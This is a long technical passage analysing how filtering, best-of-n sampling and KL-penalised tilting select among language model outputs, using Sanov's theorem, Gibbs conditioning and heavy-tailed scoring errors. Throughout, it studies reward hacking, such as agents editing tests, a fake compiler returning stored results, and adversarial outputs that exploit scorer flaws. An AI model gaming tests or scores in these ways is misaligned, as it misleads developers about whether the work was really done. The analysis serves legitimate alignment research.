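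Van Campenhout and Cover extended the theorem to many other distributions, under some technical conditions. One of their counterexamples is a variable whose possible values are 0, π and 5. Because π is irrational, the average can equal exactly π only if every draw equals π, so no tilted distribution emerges. This kind of problem matters much less when the average only has to fall within a range. An earlier theorem by the physicist Oscar Lanford, which Van Campenhout and Cover also present, covers this case for bounded scores and needs no comparable technical condition.

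The general version is called the Gibbs conditioning principle, after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. Cheng, Qian and Zhu (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions*, point out that its logic follows an argument Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1877 about the energies of gas molecules. The principle is that, given that the shares fall in the set A, any fixed number of draws behave more and more like independent draws from T, the distribution in A closest to B, as the total number of draws grows. Csiszár (1984), in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem*, proved this for a broad class of convex conditions. If the condition is a minimum average score, T is the base distribution tilted by the score.

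Yu gives a short proof that also shows how good the approximation is. Let P_n be the distribution of one roll among the batches that pass. Filtering moves the whole batch by −ln(pass rate) nats, and because fair rolls are independent, this is at least n times the divergence of a single roll:

−ln(pass rate) / n ≥ D(P_n‖B)

A geometric property of KL divergence, similar to Pythagoras' theorem, applies to convex sets:

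D(P_n‖B) ≥ D(P_n‖T) + D*

Together, the two lines give

D(P_n‖T) ≤ −ln(pass rate) / n − D*

By Sanov's theorem, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as the number of rolls grows. For 100 rolls with an average of at least 4.5, it is 0.203 − 0.178, so the distribution of a roll from a passing batch is already within 0.025 nats of the tilted die's distribution.

The limiting result can hold approximately with as few as ten draws. *Sanov's Theorem* reports a simulation that drew sets of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and kept those whose average exceeded 0.7, about 1.3% of the sets. The numbers in the kept sets had very nearly the tilted distribution expected in the limit.

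### Many parts that are roughly independent

A language model's output has many tokens, but they aren't independent, because each one depends on the text before it. The theory still holds with some dependence, though the dependence changes what the most likely way for a rare event to happen looks like.

Csiszár and colleagues extended the theorems to Markov chains, in which each element depends only on the one before it, and to scores that add up over neighboring pairs. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin many times and keep only the sequences in which at least 75% of neighboring tosses match. One way to get such a sequence is for about 85% of the tosses to be heads, or 85% tails. The log-probability of this falls by about 0.277 nats per toss. Another way is for heads and tails to stay equally common while each toss matches the previous one 75% of the time. The log-probability of this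 falls by only about 0.131 nats per toss. The second way is therefore much more likely when there are many tosses, so the selected sequences have long streaks and their tosses are no longer independent.

The first element of the sequence can be an exception to these results. Even in simple cases, its distribution can remain different from the limit, while elements far from both ends follow it. Csiszár and colleagues were surprised that linking the last element back to the first, an apparently minor change to the condition, removes this difference.

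Cheng and colleagues go further and allow the parts of a system to differ and to be strongly correlated. They separate one part from the rest. If that part is small relative to the whole and their other conditions hold, its conditional distribution is still its original distribution times an exponential factor. The exponent gains another term if the part interacts strongly with the rest.

The more serious problem for language models is a single decision that determines everything after it. An agent that decides to edit the tests doesn't have to get lucky on each test separately. The probability of that decision is roughly fixed, whereas the probability that honest work succeeds usually falls as the task gets longer. Suppose each step of honest work succeeds with a probability of 99%, and one mistake ruins the result. Suppose also that the model exploits the tests once in 1,000 attempts and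 the exploit always works.

| Steps in the task | Honest success | Exploit | Likelier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.1% | Honest work, about 370 to 1 |
| 687 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Neither |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 0.1% | Exploit, 23 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 × 10^-9 | 0.1% | Exploit, about 540,000 to 1 |

Successes in this model still concentrate on one route, and on long tasks the concentration is extreme. This happens because one route becomes less likely as the task gets longer while the other's probability stays fixed, which isn't the situation in the theorems. The likelier route leaves the probabilities of the individual steps unchanged. The fake C compiler that Zhao and colleagues observed had a similar structure, because a single decision to look up stored results handled almost all the visible tests.

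The figures also depend on the 99% success rate per step. If the model can notice and repair its mistakes, its chance of succeeding honestly falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the crossover moves to longer tasks. At 99.9% per step, the crossover comes at about 6,900 steps.

### Scores that add up

The theorems assume that the score is a sum or an average over the parts. A test suite that counts the tests passed nominally has this form. A reward model that assigns one number to a whole answer doesn't, and neither does a checker that only accepts or rejects. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* also assumes additive scores and independent tokens in its theorem linking best-of-n to tilting.

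Successful outputs can concentrate on one route even without an additive score, because the odds between routes depend on their log probabilities. In the 99% example, the final result is pass or fail, but the log probability of honest success is a sum over steps. A developer needs to know whether the difference in log probability between the main routes grows with the length of the task. Without an additive score, however, there may be no simple tilted distribution that predicts what the successful outputs will look like in detail.

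An additive score isn't always enough either. If the parts' scores are heavy-tailed, a single huge value can be more likely than many moderately high ones. Van Campenhout and Cover show this with the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. As the number of draws grows, requiring a high average hardly changes the distribution of any particular draw, no matter how high the average is.

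### How rare a success a filter can find

Limit theorems describe what happens as n grows without bound, but a developer has a limited number of samples. Filtering a billion samples can be expected to find a success only if its probability is at least about one in a billion, which is a negative log probability of at most 20.7 nats. If the second-likeliest route's negative log probability is 20% larger than the likeliest route's, as in the example of 0.10 and 0.12 nats per step, the gap is at most about 4.1 nats, so the odds favoring the likeliest route are at most 63 to 1. With 1,000 samples, they are at most 4 to 1.

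The odds of 5 × 10^8 to 1 after 1,000 steps are therefore correct, but plain sampling can't show them, because success has a probability of 4 × 10^-44 and nobody could collect even one. For successes to concentrate strongly on one route within a realistic sampling budget, the routes' log-probabilities must differ by a large fraction. For example, if the likeliest route has a probability of one in a thousand and another has twice its log-probability, or one in a million, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the first. Filtering a language model can thus easily return a mixture of two similar routes, even when the limit theorem implies that one of them must eventually dominate.

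### Ties and sets that are not convex

If a condition defines a convex set of distributions, at most one of them is closest to the original distribution, so the likeliest way to meet the condition is unique. Many natural definitions of success don't give a convex set. For example, a program written entirely in Python may run, and so may one written entirely in C, but a file that switches from one to the other halfway through will not. Sanov's theorem still gives the exponent in such cases, but several very different distributions may be equally close.

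Suppose batches of rolls now pass if their average is at least 4.5 or at most 2.5. The two ways to pass are mirror images, so half of the passing batches are tilted toward high faces and half toward low ones. Averaged over all passing batches, ones and sixes each make up 20% of the rolls and the mean is 3.5, but no single passing batch looks like this. A developer who studied only the average would see an almost fair die and miss both ways to pass.

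A small change can break such a tie. Moving the lower limit from 2.5 to 2.4 reduces the log-probability of the low route by 0.039 nats per roll. High batches then outnumber low ones by more than 50 to 1 among batches of 100 rolls, and by about 10^17 to 1 among batches of 1,000.

When several distributions are equally close to the base distribution, the survivors don't have to divide equally among them, because the probabilities of these distributions can have the same exponent but different factors in front of the exponential. Grendar argues in *Gibbs Conditioning Extended, Boltzmann Conditioning Introduced* that the survivors do divide equally, and sketches a proof, but this can't be right in general. Yu calculates the factor for convex sets in a more precise version of Sanov's theorem. It depends on the closest distribution, in particular on how much its log probabilities vary relative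 to those of the base distribution.

Suppose a batch of 100 die rolls passes if it averages at least 4.5 or contains at least 42 sixes. The probability of each falls exponentially with the number of rolls, with an exponent of about 0.178 nats per roll, and few passing batches meet both conditions. The probability of at least 42 sixes is about 2.0 × 10^-9 and that of the high average is about 1.5 × 10^-9, so roughly four batches pass through sixes for every three that pass through the average. The exponents differ in the fourth decimal place, and with 10,000 rolls and the same proportions, this difference raises the odds in favor of sixes to about eight to one. For language models, two ways of reaching a high reward are unlikely to have exactly equal exponents, but near-ties could be common, and their outcome depends on details that a comparison of exponents leaves out.

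As a threshold rises, a rare event can also suddenly gain several ways of happening that tie for likeliest. *Gibbs Conditioning, Atypical Consensus and Splitting Gibbs Measures on Random Regular Graphs* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a random network of people who each have the same number of neighbors and choose between two opinions by independent coin tosses. The paper describes what the network most likely looks like when neighbors happen to agree unusually often. With a fair coin and three neighbors each, both opinions most likely remain equally common as long as at most 75% of neighboring pairs agree. Above that level, one opinion most likely has a majority, and it can be either one.

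If the coin is slightly biased, the tie disappears and the majority goes to the favored opinion. A small tendency in the base distribution can therefore decide between two very different results once selection is strong enough. The change is sudden because the score depends on pairs of people in a branching network, which makes finding the likeliest route to a high score a non-convex problem. Scores for text or code often depend on how the parts fit together, so language models may behave similarly, though these theorems don't prove it.

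### Rising thresholds and short outputs

In the theorems, the required average stays fixed while the number of parts grows. In best-of-n, by contrast, the outputs keep roughly the same length, and drawing more of them raises the score that the winner must reach. Raising a threshold can also make one route much more likely than another, but which route is more likely can change as the threshold rises.

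Suppose the scores of honest outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one output in 10,000 is an exploit that scores far above any threshold used. At a threshold of 3, 0.135% of honest outputs pass, and they outnumber exploits by about 13 to 1. At a threshold of 4, exploits outnumber honest outputs by about 3 to 1, and at 5 by about 350 to 1. Each filter mostly selects the likeliest route at its own threshold, but a forecast based on the results at 3 would be badly wrong at 5. A developer who plans to raise the threshold therefore has to estimate how each route's pass rate will fall.

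A single short output may have no repeated parts. If we roll a die once and keep the result only if it is at least 5, fives and sixes are equally common, as Bayes' rule requires. A tilted die with the same average, 5.5, would show a six 66% of the time, a five 22% of the time, and a lower number the remaining 11%. The tilted die gives the right probabilities for one roll among many whose average is at least 5.5, but not for a single roll filtered this way.

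The same applies to a model that answers a question in one word. The odds formula still holds, but the survivors need not concentrate on one route, so predicting their routes requires fairly precise estimates of each route's probability. On a long task where each step lowers a route's probability, it may be enough to know which route's probability falls less per step.

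## How filtering, best-of-n and tilting differ in the route they favour

A filter treats all passing outputs alike, however far above the threshold they score, so it favors the route most likely to produce a passing output under the base model. Best-of-n and tilting also distinguish among high scores, but in different ways. The three procedures can therefore favor different routes even with the same base model and scoring function.

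### Three ways of weighting a score

Filtering, best-of-n and tilting each multiply an output's base probability by a weight that depends only on the score and never falls as the score rises. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) puts best-of-n and KL-penalised training in this class, and filtering belongs to it too.

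| Procedure | Weight on an output with score s |
|---|---|
| Filtering | 1/q if s reaches the threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Best-of-n | n · u^(n−1) |
| Tilting | exp(c · s) / Z |

Here q is the pass rate, and u is the output's score quantile, the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher. The best-of-n weight assumes that ties are rare. The winner's quantile is at most u only if all n draws have quantiles of at most u, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1). A single draw's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so this density is also the best-of-n weight.

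With n = 100, the weight is 100 at the top, about 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. Best-of-100 is therefore much like a filter for the top 1% with a gradual cutoff. About 63% of winners come from the top 1%, and 99.4% come from the top 5%.

Tilting trades route cost against score. If every output on a route has the same score, the logarithm of the route's share is

c · score − route cost − ln Z

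so a route that costs k nats more than another overtakes it when its score is more than k/c higher. For example, suppose that a base model solves a task 10% of the time, for a score of 1, and finds an exploit 0.1% of the time, for a score of 3. All other outputs score 0. The exploit costs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, more than honest work.

- A filter with a threshold of 1 returns 100 honest solutions for every exploit, while a threshold of 2 leaves only exploits.
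- Tilting returns more exploits than honest solutions once c exceeds 2.3.
- Best-of-n does so once n exceeds about 693.

Raising the exploit's score from 3 to 300 would not change either of these filters or best-of-n, but it would lower the constant at which tilting starts to favour the exploit from 2.3 to about 0.015.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes it as tilting by the logarithm of the quantile, ln u, instead of by the score itself, with a constant of n − 1. Since ln u cannot exceed zero, an output already at the top gains no extra weight from a higher score.

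Using ranks makes sense when the scale of the score is arbitrary. Gui and colleagues point out that comparisons between pairs of answers show only which answer people prefer, so any transformation of the score that keeps the order fits them equally well. They therefore measure success by the win rate, which is how often a selected output beats a fresh draw from the base model. They prove that tilting by u gives the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), which is very close to this optimum. With n = 10, it wins 90.91% of the time, compared with 90.95% for the optimal method at the same divergence.

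### What all three procedures preserve

All three procedures weight an output only by its score, so they differ only in how often they return each score. Two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had under the base model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves more generally that tilting preserves the base model's distribution among outputs with a given score. If 30% of the base model's outputs with a score of 90 are exploits, then 30% of the tilted model's outputs with that score are too.

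This helps with a 2022 dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A commenter called davidad argued that people tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, and that in ordinary text such answers also tend to be coherent. Filtering would preserve this connection, while reinforcement learning would break it by optimising the look alone. Buck (2022), in the discussion of *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, replied that ideal KL-penalised training produces a reweighted base model, which doesn't generally suffer from this problem more than best-of-n does. Buck's reply is correct for ideal tilting, though actual training may not reach the ideal distribution. Which procedure does worse at a given reward depends on how score and quality are jointly distributed.

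### A million ordinary sentences and one adversarial one

Another commenter on Buck's post, LawrenceC, gave an example in which the joint distribution matters a great deal. In it, a model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000 because of a flaw in the scoring. All the sentences are equally probable.

About 10,000 ordinary sentences score above 99, so a filter with that threshold returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times. Best-of-100 returns it equally rarely, because the sentence can win only if it is among the 100 draws. Its chance of winning reaches one half at about 693,000 draws.

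Under tilting, the adversarial sentence has a weight of e^(100,000c), while the ordinary sentences together have a weight of

1,000,000 · (e^(100c) − 1) / (100c)

The two are equal when c is about 1.38 × 10^-4. At that value, an ordinary sentence with a score of 100 has only 1.4% more weight than one with a score of 0.

| Tilting constant | Probability of the adversarial sentence | Average score of the ordinary sentences |
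|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.00 |
| 1.00 × 10^-4 | 2.1% | 50.08 |
| 1.38 × 10^-4 | 49% | 50.12 |
| 2.00 × 10^-4 | 99.8% | 50.17 |

The ordinary sentences that pass the filter have an average reward of 99.5. Tilting would need a constant of about 2 to raise the average for ordinary sentences that far, which is over 14,000 times the value at which it starts to favour the adversarial sentence. So no setting makes tilting reliably choose good ordinary sentences, which is why LawrenceC called the right KL penalty very tricky, if not impossible, to find.

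The filter and tilting differ just as much when both move equally far from the base model. The filter's KL divergence is 4.6 nats, and a tilted model with the same divergence returns the adversarial sentence about 38% of the time. Its average score, which tilting maximises, is about 38,000, compared with 109 for the filter.

Making the adversarial sentence rarer does little to protect the ideal tilted model. If the sentence's base probability were 10^-30 instead of one in a million, it would take over at a constant of 6.9 × 10^-4, only five times as high as before. At that probability, filtering and best-of-n would almost certainly never return it. An actual training run that never sampled the sentence could not learn from its score either, so the ideal model's weakness may not appear in practice.

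LawrenceC noted that the problem disappears if the developer clips very large scores. With a cap of 100, tilting with a constant of 2 returns the adversarial sentence about one time in 5,000, much like best-of-200. But the developer has to know roughly how high a legitimate score can be, and clipping doesn't prevent exploits that score below the cap.

### KL-penalised training as Bayesian updating

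Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, then renormalises. Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior, the exponential of the score divided by β is the probability of the evidence, and the tilted model is the posterior. Training then approximates this posterior as closely as possible, a standard technique called variational inference.

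A randomised filter makes the analogy concrete. Suppose that a developer draws outputs from the base model and keeps each one with probability

exp(c · (s − highest possible score))

The outputs that survive have exactly the tilted distribution, so tilting is also conditioning, but on passing a random test instead of a fixed threshold. In the adversarial sentence example, the highest score is 100,000. With a constant of 1.38 × 10^-4, the test always accepts the adversarial sentence but accepts even the best ordinary sentence only about once in a million tries. Since the model produces a million ordinary sentences for each adversarial one, the two kinds are about equally common among the survivors.

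The claim about the likeliest route therefore still holds for tilting if "success" means passing the randomised test. But it is less useful for prediction, because the chance of passing depends on how high each route scores, and a developer who knows only which routes reach a threshold cannot calculate that chance.

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view because it separates two kinds of failure. A developer may specify the wrong posterior, for example by using a flawed score, or may fail to approximate the right one. The adversarial sentence results from specifying the wrong posterior, so a better training algorithm would only reproduce it more faithfully.

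For pass/fail scores, the randomised test becomes an ordinary filter as the penalty shrinks. If passing outputs score 1 and failing ones 0, tilting with constant c accepts every pass and a fraction e^(−c) of failures. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the tilted model approaches the filtered base model as β approaches zero, and relates β to the share μ of outputs that should pass:

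1/β = c = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]

On the hard programming task described earlier, where 0.498% of samples passed, raising the pass rate to 99% by tilting requires a constant of 9.9, or a β of about 0.10. Exploits still make up about 80% of the passes, because they score the same as honest solutions.

Without the small remaining penalty, every model that always passes would have the same average score as the filtered model, including one that only repeats a single memorised passing answer. Dymetman shows that the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all models that always pass, so even a tiny penalty on that divergence makes it the best of them.

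With more than two score levels, a stronger tilt leads to the base model conditioned on the highest score available, not to a filter at a chosen threshold. In LawrenceC's example, that leaves only the adversarial sentence. To make "above 99" the target of KL-penalised training, the developer would first have to replace the scores with pass or fail at 99.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

The best-of-n weight gives its KL divergence from the base model directly. The divergence is the average logarithm of the weight over the winners:

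ln n + (n − 1) · average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

since ln u averages −1/n when u has density n·u^(n−1). For n = 10 this is 1.40 nats, for n = 100 it is 3.62, and for n = 10,000 it is 8.21. A filter that keeps the top 1/n of outputs has a divergence of ln n, which is almost 1 nat more when n is large. Best-of-n moves less because about 37% of its winners come from below that top fraction.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound, and they also bounded its error. If all scores are distinct and no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-100 and outputs no more probable than one in a billion, that is about 0.00002 nats. Ties can make the error much larger. With a pass/fail score, for example, best-of-n approaches the filtered model as n grows, so the divergence never exceeds −ln q, however many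 draws the developer makes.

Best-of-n and tilting also spread their changes differently over a set of prompts. If ties are rare, best-of-n moves the model equally far on every prompt because it uses only ranks. Tilting with a single constant c moves it further on prompts where scores vary more. If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average by cσ² and produces a divergence of c²σ²/2, so a prompt with three times the standard deviation has nine times the divergence. This is reasonable if the variation reflects quality, but if it comes from a scoring flaw on a few prompts, tilting changes the model most on those prompts.

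### When best-of-n and tilting agree

Despite these differences, best-of-n and tilting can give nearly the same results. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang and colleagues prove this for a simplified language model that draws each of its m tokens independently from the same distribution. The score is a sum over the tokens. If n grows as e^(mδ), and tilting is as strong as a KL divergence of mδ allows, then

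D(best-of-n ‖ tilted model) / m → 0 as m grows

By Sanov's theorem, e^(mδ) draws almost certainly include the patterns of token shares whose divergence from the base model is below δ and none whose divergence is above it. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring pattern that appears, which is close to the tilted distribution, the highest-scoring distribution within a divergence of δ.

To get from similar scores to similar distributions, the proof uses a lemma that holds for any language model. If a model P stays within the KL divergence of the tilted model T, then

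D(P‖T) ≤ c · (average score of T − average score of P)

A model that scores nearly as high as the tilted model within the same KL budget must therefore have nearly the same distribution. With the adversarial sentence, the filter's average score was about 38,000 lower than the tilted model's, so the lemma allows their distributions to be very different.

Even in the simplified model, best-of-n and tilting differ for short outputs. In an example from Yang and colleagues with two tokens and n = 2, the tilted model draws its tokens independently, but best-of-n does not. Under best-of-n, the highest-scoring token appears in each position 33.4% of the time and in both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% if the positions were independent.

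Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, and to scores that add up over neighboring contexts. This is closer to how language models work. However, the theorem assumes that the process can eventually reach any context from any other, so the effect of an early choice fades. The effect of an agent's decision to edit the tests may not fade in this way.

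They also determined when best-of-n and tilting coincide exactly for a single output, assuming that no two draws have the same score. Best-of-n tilts by (n − 1) · ln u and ordinary tilting by c · s, so the two are identical only if the score is a linear function of ln u. This requires

u = exp( c · (s − b) / (n − 1) ) for scores s up to a maximum b

In other words, the distance of a random output's score below the maximum follows an exponential distribution. Many outputs then score close to the maximum, and none can be far ahead of the others. For a corresponding model with d equally likely outputs, the match is no longer exact, and the divergence between the two procedures is roughly n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and a thousand outputs, this is less than a millionth of a nat.

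Best-of-n and tilting have also given similar results outside the theorems' conditions. Yang and colleagues generated random base models and random scores with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and found a divergence between the two procedures of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with tilting over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. With either procedure, the gain in gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. These results suggest that the two procedures behave similarly when no score is an extreme outlier, but they are weak evidence about rare exploits, which 8,192 samples might not include.

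### What the equivalence theorems leave open

The theorems show that the divergence per token vanishes, but the total divergence need not. Suppose one procedure uses an exploit 1% of the time, the other uses it 99% of the time, and they otherwise behave identically. The divergence between them is 4.5 nats, which is only 0.00045 nats per token in an output of 10,000 tokens. Two procedures can therefore have a small divergence per token and still usually choose different routes. The theorems' assumptions exclude a single decision of this kind, but real agents make such decisions.

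Best-of-n would also need e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21, to shift the model by 0.1 nats per token on a 500-token answer. With 1,000 draws, the shift is at most 0.014 nats per token.

The theorems don't cover pass/fail scores, which aren't sums over tokens, but best-of-n and tilting still favour the same route to a pass. Both keep the base model's odds among passes and among failures, so they can differ only in how many failures they return. In the first worked example, tilting with a constant of 2.82 would give the same shares of failures, honest solutions and edited tests as best-of-10. No theorem here guarantees that the two procedures favour the same route when the score is graded and depends on the whole output, such as the share of tests passed or the number from a reward model.

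### Errors on rare outputs and errors on common ones

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates exact results for two flawed scorers and a model with five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
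| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates the two rarest outputs, and Scorer B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi calculates the effects of best-of-n and tilting, and the results for filtering follow from the same numbers.

| Selection | Average quality with scorer A | Average quality with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Filter, score at least 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
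| Filter, score at least 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Tilting, constant of 6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Tilting, constant of 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

With scorer A, moderate selection works well under all three procedures because the overrated outputs are rare. The filter at 0.8 does best, since output c makes up 80% of what it keeps. But c scores exactly 0.8, so a filter at 0.9 discards it and keeps mostly d. Quality declines more gradually under best-of-n and tilting. It peaks at about n = 8 for best-of-n and a constant of about 6 for tilting, then falls as they give more weight to d and e.

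With scorer B, even light selection lowers the quality, and best-of-n does worst. Output a scores only 0.05 more than the much better output c, but best-of-n returns a whenever it is among the draws, however small its lead. With eight draws, that happens 99.6% of the time. Tilting responds only weakly to such a small lead. The weakness of the tilts in the table explains only part of the difference. Best-of-4 and tilting with a constant of 20 move about equally far from the base model, at 0.49 and 0.47 nats, but their average qualities are 0.05 and 0.09.

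By contrast, tilting was much more vulnerable than best-of-n to the adversarial sentence, because the scoring error was huge and the output was rare. A developer choosing between the two therefore needs to know how large the scoring errors are and how often the base model produces the misscored outputs. Filtering is least vulnerable when the overrated outputs are much rarer than the good ones that also pass. It helps little with scorer B, because the overrated output is already the base model's most common behavior.

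Limiting how far selection can move the model doesn't always help either. Wahi models prompt editing as a tilt in one fixed direction with a capped strength. With scorer A, this restriction stops the model from concentrating on e, and quality is still 0.60 at the largest allowed strength. With scorer B, quality falls to 0.04 under the same cap because the overrated output was already very common.

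If all scoring errors lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of D nats can raise the average scoring error by at most M · √(D/2). The average error can never rise by more than M, so this bound is informative only when D is below 2 nats. By the best-of-n formula, that means 19 draws or fewer.

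## Whether an extreme score reflects quality or scoring error

An output can score very high because it is very good or because the scoring badly overrates it. Strong selection favors whichever is more likely under the base model. Which is more likely depends on how quickly very high quality and very large scoring errors become rare, and on whether bad outputs tend to have larger errors than good ones.

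### The single big jump

Suppose first that quality and error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. A score of 8 could be the sum of 4 and 4, or of 8 and 0. The normal density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the even split has a density proportional to e^(−16) and the uneven one to e^(−32), which makes the even split about nine million times as likely.

Now suppose that quality and error each exceed x with probability x^(−3), for x of at least 1. This power law is heavy-tailed, and its density is proportional to x^(−4). A score of 100 could be the sum of 50 and 50, or of 99 and 1. This time the uneven split is about 400,000 times as likely, because one extreme value is much more likely than two large ones together.

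Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studied two independent positive variables that have the same distribution and a known, very large sum. If the logarithm of their density is convex (curves upward) at large values, one variable supplies almost the whole sum, given a further technical condition that common distributions meet, and if it is concave (curves downward), the two contribute almost equally. The logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line, so every split is equally likely.

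This boundary nearly coincides with the one between heavy and light tails. Lehtomaa found that a density proportional to e^(−x−√x) is light-tailed but still produces a single big jump. A density proportional to e^(−x+√x) gives extreme values more often, yet two variables drawn from it contribute equally to a large sum.

The same is true of longer sums. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, conditioned many independent draws from a subexponential distribution on having a very large sum. Subexponential distributions are a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed ones and include power laws and the lognormal. In the limit, the largest draw has the distribution of a single draw that exceeds the required sum by itself, and all the others keep their original distribution. For the die that averages 4.5, by contrast, the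 condition shifts the distribution of every roll slightly toward higher numbers.

The single-jump approximation can be poor for moderately large sums. *Quantitative Bounds for Large Deviations of Heavy Tailed Random Variables* (Vogel, 2022) gives a bound on its relative error. For one power law with infinite variance, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), where n is the number of draws, so a thousand times as many draws reduce it only fourfold. Vogel also restates a known result that when the variance is finite, a moderate excess is still spread across many draws. With 10,000 draws from a distribution whose tail falls as x^(−3), a single jump becomes the likelier explanation only when the sum is about three standard deviations above its mean.

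### Filtering when error is independent of quality

Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use their title phrase for the case in which strong selection raises the score without limit but leaves quality no better than the base average. They proved that filtering has this result, as the threshold rises, under three conditions:

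- The error is independent of the quality and has a subexponential distribution.
- The quality has a finite mean.
- Extreme qualities are rarer than equally extreme errors by more than a linear factor, so that Pr(quality > t) · t^p / Pr(error > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The result follows from the pass rates. Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability x^(−3) and the threshold is 100. An output with a quality of 0 passes once in a million times. An output with a quality of 5 needs an error above only 95, which is 17% more likely. This advantage shrinks as the threshold rises, so the filter keeps good and mediocre outputs in almost their original proportions. Outputs with a quality of 100 would pass without error and could raise the average a great deal, but the third condition makes them too rare to raise it much.

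A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 gives a very different result. At a threshold of 6, an output with a quality of 1 is 290 times as likely to pass as one with a quality of 0, and the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues proved that average quality then grows without limit, provided that the quality has a finite mean and no maximum. Their condition on the error is that

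Pr(error > t + 1) / Pr(error > t) → 0 as t grows

For any level c, this makes survivors with quality above c + 1 eventually outnumber those with quality below c by an arbitrarily large factor. Being light-tailed isn't quite enough, because the condition excludes exponential tails, for which the ratio stays constant. If quality and error are both normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, outputs that score 10 have an average quality of 8 and an average error of 2.

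Extreme scores can reflect quality even when scoring error is heavy-tailed. Drake, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier online post about the same theorems, points out that the roles of quality and error can be swapped. If quality has a much heavier tail than error, quality accounts for the extreme scores and the average error returns to its base level. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, an output that passes the filter owes its score almost entirely to one of them, and either is equally likely.

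When scoring error is independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Filtering therefore never lowers average quality, whatever the threshold or the tails of the distributions, though it may not raise it. The same holds for best-of-n and tilting, because their weights never fall as the score rises.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. They gave quality a standard deviation of 2 and, in most cases, gave the error a standard deviation of 1, so that ordinary differences in score mostly reflected quality. With normal error, quality rose steadily with n. They also paired each of two quality distributions with lognormal error and two kinds of Student-t error (bell-shaped with power-law tails), and quality rose and then fell in all six combinations. The decline began at an n of about 100 to 1,000 in five combinations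 and much later in the sixth. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never raised quality noticeably.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep a model close to the outputs on which the score is reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can then have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

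The construction raises the probability of outputs that score above a threshold t and leaves all other relative probabilities unchanged. In the table, the new model produces these outputs with probability 10/t. The base model's scores exceed x with probability x^(−3) in one case and e^(−x) in the other.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL divergence, power-law scores | KL divergence, exponential scores |
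|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average score rises by about 15 in every row for the power law and by about 10 for the exponential distribution. The divergence is roughly the new share times the logarithm of the factor by which that share has grown. As t increases, the new share falls. The logarithm grows much more slowly than t with a power law, so the divergence falls toward zero, but with an exponential tail it grows in proportion to t, which offsets the falling share and keeps the divergence roughly constant.

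Light-tailed scores do not allow this. For any constant c above zero, a standard inequality limits the average score of a model P:

average score of P ≤ [D(P‖B) + ln(average of e^(c·s) under B)] / c

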